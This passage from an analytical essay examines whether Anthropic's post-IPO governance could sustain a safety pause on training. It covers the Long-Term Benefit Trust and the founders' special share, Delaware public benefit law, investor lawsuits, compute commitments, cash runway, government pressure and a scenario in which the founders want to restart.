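While the founders agree with one another, the Trust adds very little to this. If the Trust vanished and the general stockholders elected all seven directors, the founders would choose all seven. A pause that the founders wanted might even be safer without the Trust, because its four directors can currently outvote the founders' three and might decide after a year that the pause had gone on long enough. The trustees could then replace those four, so part of the Trust's job would be to protect the pause from directors it had elected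 itself.

The Trust matters much more if the founders fall out or leave. The table assumes that, without the Trust, its four seats would pass to the general stockholders.

| The founders | With the Trust | Without the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vote together | Investors cannot win a seat | Investors cannot win a seat |
| Cannot agree, so their votes follow the Class A vote | Investors can win three seats | Investors can win all seven, perhaps at one meeting |
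| Have lost the Class F share | Investors can win three seats, over several years | Investors can win a majority in two annual meetings |

The Trust is already useful as insurance, because the founders could deadlock now, and a long and expensive pause is a likely cause. Once the founders' share has lapsed, the Trust becomes the main obstacle to a takeover. A buyer with most of the Class A stock would still have to win over the trustees or assemble the supermajority needed to abolish the Trust.

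Public benefit law allows directors to continue a pause that costs stockholders money, but it does not keep them in office.

### How much profit directors may give up

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have a weak legal position if they openly put the public ahead of stockholders. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down one of the main defenses that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-ads website, had adopted against eBay, a minority stockholder. The founders had acted partly to preserve the site's culture of community service. The judge wrote that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that admittedly did not seek to maximize its value for stockholders. Directors of such a company would have to justify a pause as good for long-term profits, perhaps because a disaster would destroy the business. That may often be true, but they would have to say it even when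 it was not their real reason.

Anthropic's directors can be franker, because they have to balance stockholders' interests against those of the public. They could write in the minutes that a pause would cost $20 billion and that the danger justified it, but they would have to take the loss into account. A careful board would record how much it expected to lose, whether a shorter delay would be enough, and what evidence would allow work to restart.

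Remarks attributed to Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, have caused some confusion about whether the Trust could protect a pause. In 2024 *TIME* magazine reported Israel as saying that even the directors elected by the Trust owe stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The magazine inferred that those directors probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman. Some critics concluded that Israel thought the board could not dismiss its chief executive if this would greatly reduce profits. If so, they argued, the Trust could hardly be a check on the company. They also thought the claim was probably wrong in law, since the board of a public benefit corporation could win in court if it had followed a reasonable process and seriously considered the stockholders' interests.

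The critics have the better view of the law, but they may have been disagreeing with the magazine more than with Israel. Directors owe duties to stockholders, but they can meet those duties and still make a decision that costs stockholders a great deal. The episode still matters because a part-time director facing an angry chief executive would ask the company's lawyers what the law allows, and a cautious answer could end the discussion. The trustees and their directors would do well to get independent legal advice before a dispute over a pause begins.

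### Who could sue

An investor who thought the board had struck the wrong balance would need $2 million of stock (about 24,000 shares at the offering price) to sue. Investors can pool their shares to reach that amount, so a determined law firm could probably find enough clients within days.

Winning would be much harder. The investors would be suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Anthropic. They would normally first have to ask the board to bring the case, or show that the directors could not judge that request fairly. The court would then apply the lenient test for balancing decisions. Even if the directors failed it, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under Delaware's statute where there is no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions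 but not for disloyal ones. An investor who wanted the pause to continue would face the same obstacles in suing over a restart.

Suing the trustees is harder still for an outsider. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the newly public Trust Agreement lets outside stockholders enforce it only if they hold at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the founders' Class F share and any shares owned by trustees. They must also have held their shares for a year and must keep them until the case ends. The founders' own shares and those sold in the offering come to about 2.8 billion Class A shares, so a tenth would be worth at least $23 billion at the offering price. Nobody who first bought stock in the offering can meet the one-year requirement before November 2027.

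The easiest lawsuit to bring would be over misleading investors about a pause. If the board voted to withhold a model and an executive then told investors that the launch was on schedule, federal securities law would apply, and neither the Trust nor Anthropic's public benefit status would be a defense. Anthropic has reduced this risk by warning investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model, but that warning would not excuse a false statement about a particular launch.

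### The share price and staff pay

A falling share price doesn't take money out of Anthropic. On November 20, its second day of trading, the stock dropped back to nearly $83 before closing at $88.91. But Zinner points out that those trades were between investors and did not change how much money the company had raised.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce its employees' pay. An engineer with $3 million in unvested stock would lose $1.5 million if the price halved, and a rival that was still training new models could offer to make up the difference. Anthropic could issue more shares to its staff, but it would need twice as many at half the price to provide the same pay, which would dilute every other stockholder. It could also afford to pay cash bonuses for a while.

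Some researchers would leave even if paid well, because a halt to training would take away the work they came to do. Others might be glad to spend a year on safety. The trustees have no say over pay and cannot stop anyone from resigning. OpenAI's employees supported a popular chief executive in their revolt, which Stokel-Walker says came with huge pressure from investors. Anthropic's employees would have no such leader to support, because their leaders would back the pause.

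### Lenders and computing contracts

Anthropic ordered its computing power years ahead, assuming it would keep growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the $900.9 billion is for computing and infrastructure. The final prospectus gives much the same figures.

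| Arrangement | Terms that matter in a long pause |
|---|---|
| Cloud capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion, owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Computing power from SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery; either side can end it on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027 |
| Up to $42 billion in notes that Broadcom accepts in place of chip rent | 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" |
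| Google's remaining financing, $10 billion | Google can tie the money to revenue targets |
| AMD's remaining financing, up to $2.5 billion | Depends on the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |

Sean (2026) reports the cloud figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* and adds that Anthropic pays only as the companies provide the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) describe the SpaceX agreements in *Anthropic, Amended* and expect that Anthropic would give these up first. Rijo found the terms of the Broadcom notes and the Google financing in the exhibits.

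The penalties in the table depend more on lost revenue than on a pause itself. If Anthropic missed Google's targets, it would lose access to money it had been counting on. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so nobody outside the two companies can say how close a pause would bring it to missing them. Failing to pay rent would be the more serious breach, but that becomes likely only if Anthropic is short of cash. AMD's money could stop earlier, since Anthropic may have no reason to deploy more chips after pausing training.

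The suppliers cannot use their Class N shares to vote out the board over a pause, but the Trust cannot change what Anthropic owes them.

A halt to training would leave a lot of hardware idle. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all its computing and infrastructure costs for those months at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. If the pause covered only training, the company could reduce its losses by using the spare capacity to serve more customers. Managers would also have billions of dollars of unused machines every quarter, and would be increasingly tempted to start just one training run.

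### How long Anthropic could afford it

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count. It raised $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from the private sale to suppliers and other companies, and expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. That brings its total to roughly $248 billion.

A rough estimate of how long this would last needs some further assumptions:

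- The clock starts on October 1, 2026, as if the money from the offering had already arrived.
- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion of its commitments in the first year and about $117 billion in each later year, which spreads the rest of the $451.6 billion evenly to the end of 2030.
- Its other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, leaving out a $2.0 billion charge that used no cash.
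- It raises no new money, cancels nothing and buys no extra computing power.

In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year.

| Revenue during the pause | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | The money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $26 billion | $72 billion | About 4 years |
| Falls by half at once | $59 billion | $106 billion | Just under 3 years |
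| Stops completely | $93 billion | $140 billion | About 2 years |

If Anthropic stopped training but kept selling its existing models, it would probably fall between the top two rows. Customers could leave quickly. Business customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Many customers would stay for a while because switching takes work, but a much better model from a rival would give them a good reason to leave.

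The later bills are the least certain part of the estimate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or come with a right to terminate, and nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. If a quarter of the later bills never came due, Anthropic could last about three and a half years in the middle case. If it had to pay more of them early, it would have less time.

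Financial pressure would therefore not force Anthropic to end a short pause. Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills and executives' pay. On the assumptions above, 90 days with no revenue would cost about $23 billion, less than a tenth of the company's money. In a two-year pause, lenders would see the larger bills coming and start asking for better terms long before the cash ran out.

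The Trust could not protect a pause if Anthropic went bankrupt. A court can approve a plan that cancels a bankrupt company's existing shares, presumably including the Class T share, and gives control to its creditors. The creditors would then own some of the most valuable AI models in the world and would want to earn their money back.

### Governments

A government that wanted Anthropic's next model would not need a board seat either. In 2026, the US Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over limits on military uses of its models. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic still lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

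The court protected Anthropic in that dispute, and the Trust had no legal means to do so. A pause might be harder to defend in court. Officials could argue that the pause was helping China, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize certain national defense orders. No court has decided whether the government could use the act to make a company train an AI model.

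The trustees could still help convince officials of a danger. Officials who would suspect Amodei of making excuses for a late product might believe Richard Fontaine, the trustee who is a national security expert. The government could also require Anthropic's rivals to stop, so that Anthropic would lose much less by pausing.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a public company can lose its scruples even if most of its owners have some. For example, a stockholder with 100 shares might prefer Anthropic to keep its pause. A bidder who plans to end it offers $10 a share above the market price. The stockholder reasons that 100 shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, and sells for the extra $1,000. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder gets the company even though most of its owners would rather not have sold it.

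*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that their unusual structures may not be enough, because the companies depend on investors and on scarce, highly paid staff who can push them toward profit.

Anthropic's new share structure answers the takeover version of the argument well, since no bidder can buy a majority of the general vote while the founders' share exists. It does less to address the company's dependence on investors. Anthropic's cash is the best reply to that concern, because a company that can pay its bills for two years doesn't have to please investors next month. But Anthropic raised that money by promising growth, and its spending commitments will use up the cash faster each year.

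After the filing, Roberto Tallarita, who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights at Harvard Law School, discussed the same problem with Frazier (2026). In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier asked him what would make a commitment to safety last when it was in "stark tension with profit". Voting rights are only part of an answer, because the people who have the votes to continue a pause also need a reason to accept the losses. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

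Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite failure, in which guardians hold out for too long. Gioino (2026) recounts their main example in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission and chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next months. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

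Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust, and he expects the trustees to give way if investors really dislike their plans. He said this in June, before the founders received their special share. If that share counts toward the supermajority, investors can no longer end the Trust alone, and trustees who support a pause that the founders also want have much less reason to give way. The Ben & Jerry's case is a closer parallel to a dispute in which the founders have changed their minds.

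### If the founders want to restart

Eight months into a pause, Amodei might decide that the danger has passed. The other founders and the investors might welcome this while the trustees still think the evidence is poor. The founders' 50.1% would then work against the pause. Public benefit law would not prevent a restart either, because the lenient test that protected the decision to stop would also protect a decision to start again. Only the Trust could still protect the pause.

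How well the Trust could protect a pause depends heavily on who ordered it. If Amodei ordered it himself as chief executive, he could quickly reverse it, and the trustees would need a board majority to impose a new pause while the training run continued. If the board had passed a resolution that only another board vote could lift, the founders would need the majority instead. On a full board, their three directors would have to persuade one of the Trust's four. With one of the Trust's seats empty, a three-to-three vote would leave the pause in place, unless Amodei still had the power to break ties.

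The trustees should therefore ask for a resolution at the beginning, when everybody agrees and management gives up little by accepting it. Sharma suggests that companies specify in advance what must change before work restarts and who can override the pause, and record the reasons for any override before a release. A resolution could include all of this. The board could repeal it later, but again only by a majority.

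The founders would have other ways to apply pressure. The Trust Agreement lets the company and the holder of the Class F share enforce its terms without meeting the 10% requirement, so the founders could sue the trustees for neglecting profit more easily than outside investors could. They could also join angry investors in trying to abolish the Trust, or threaten to leave and start another company.

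Opponents of the pause may not need to do any of this if one Class T director changes sides. The trustees could replace most of those directors within days. But to replace the designated director, they might need to win an employee vote, and by then the employees' shares would have been losing value for eight months.
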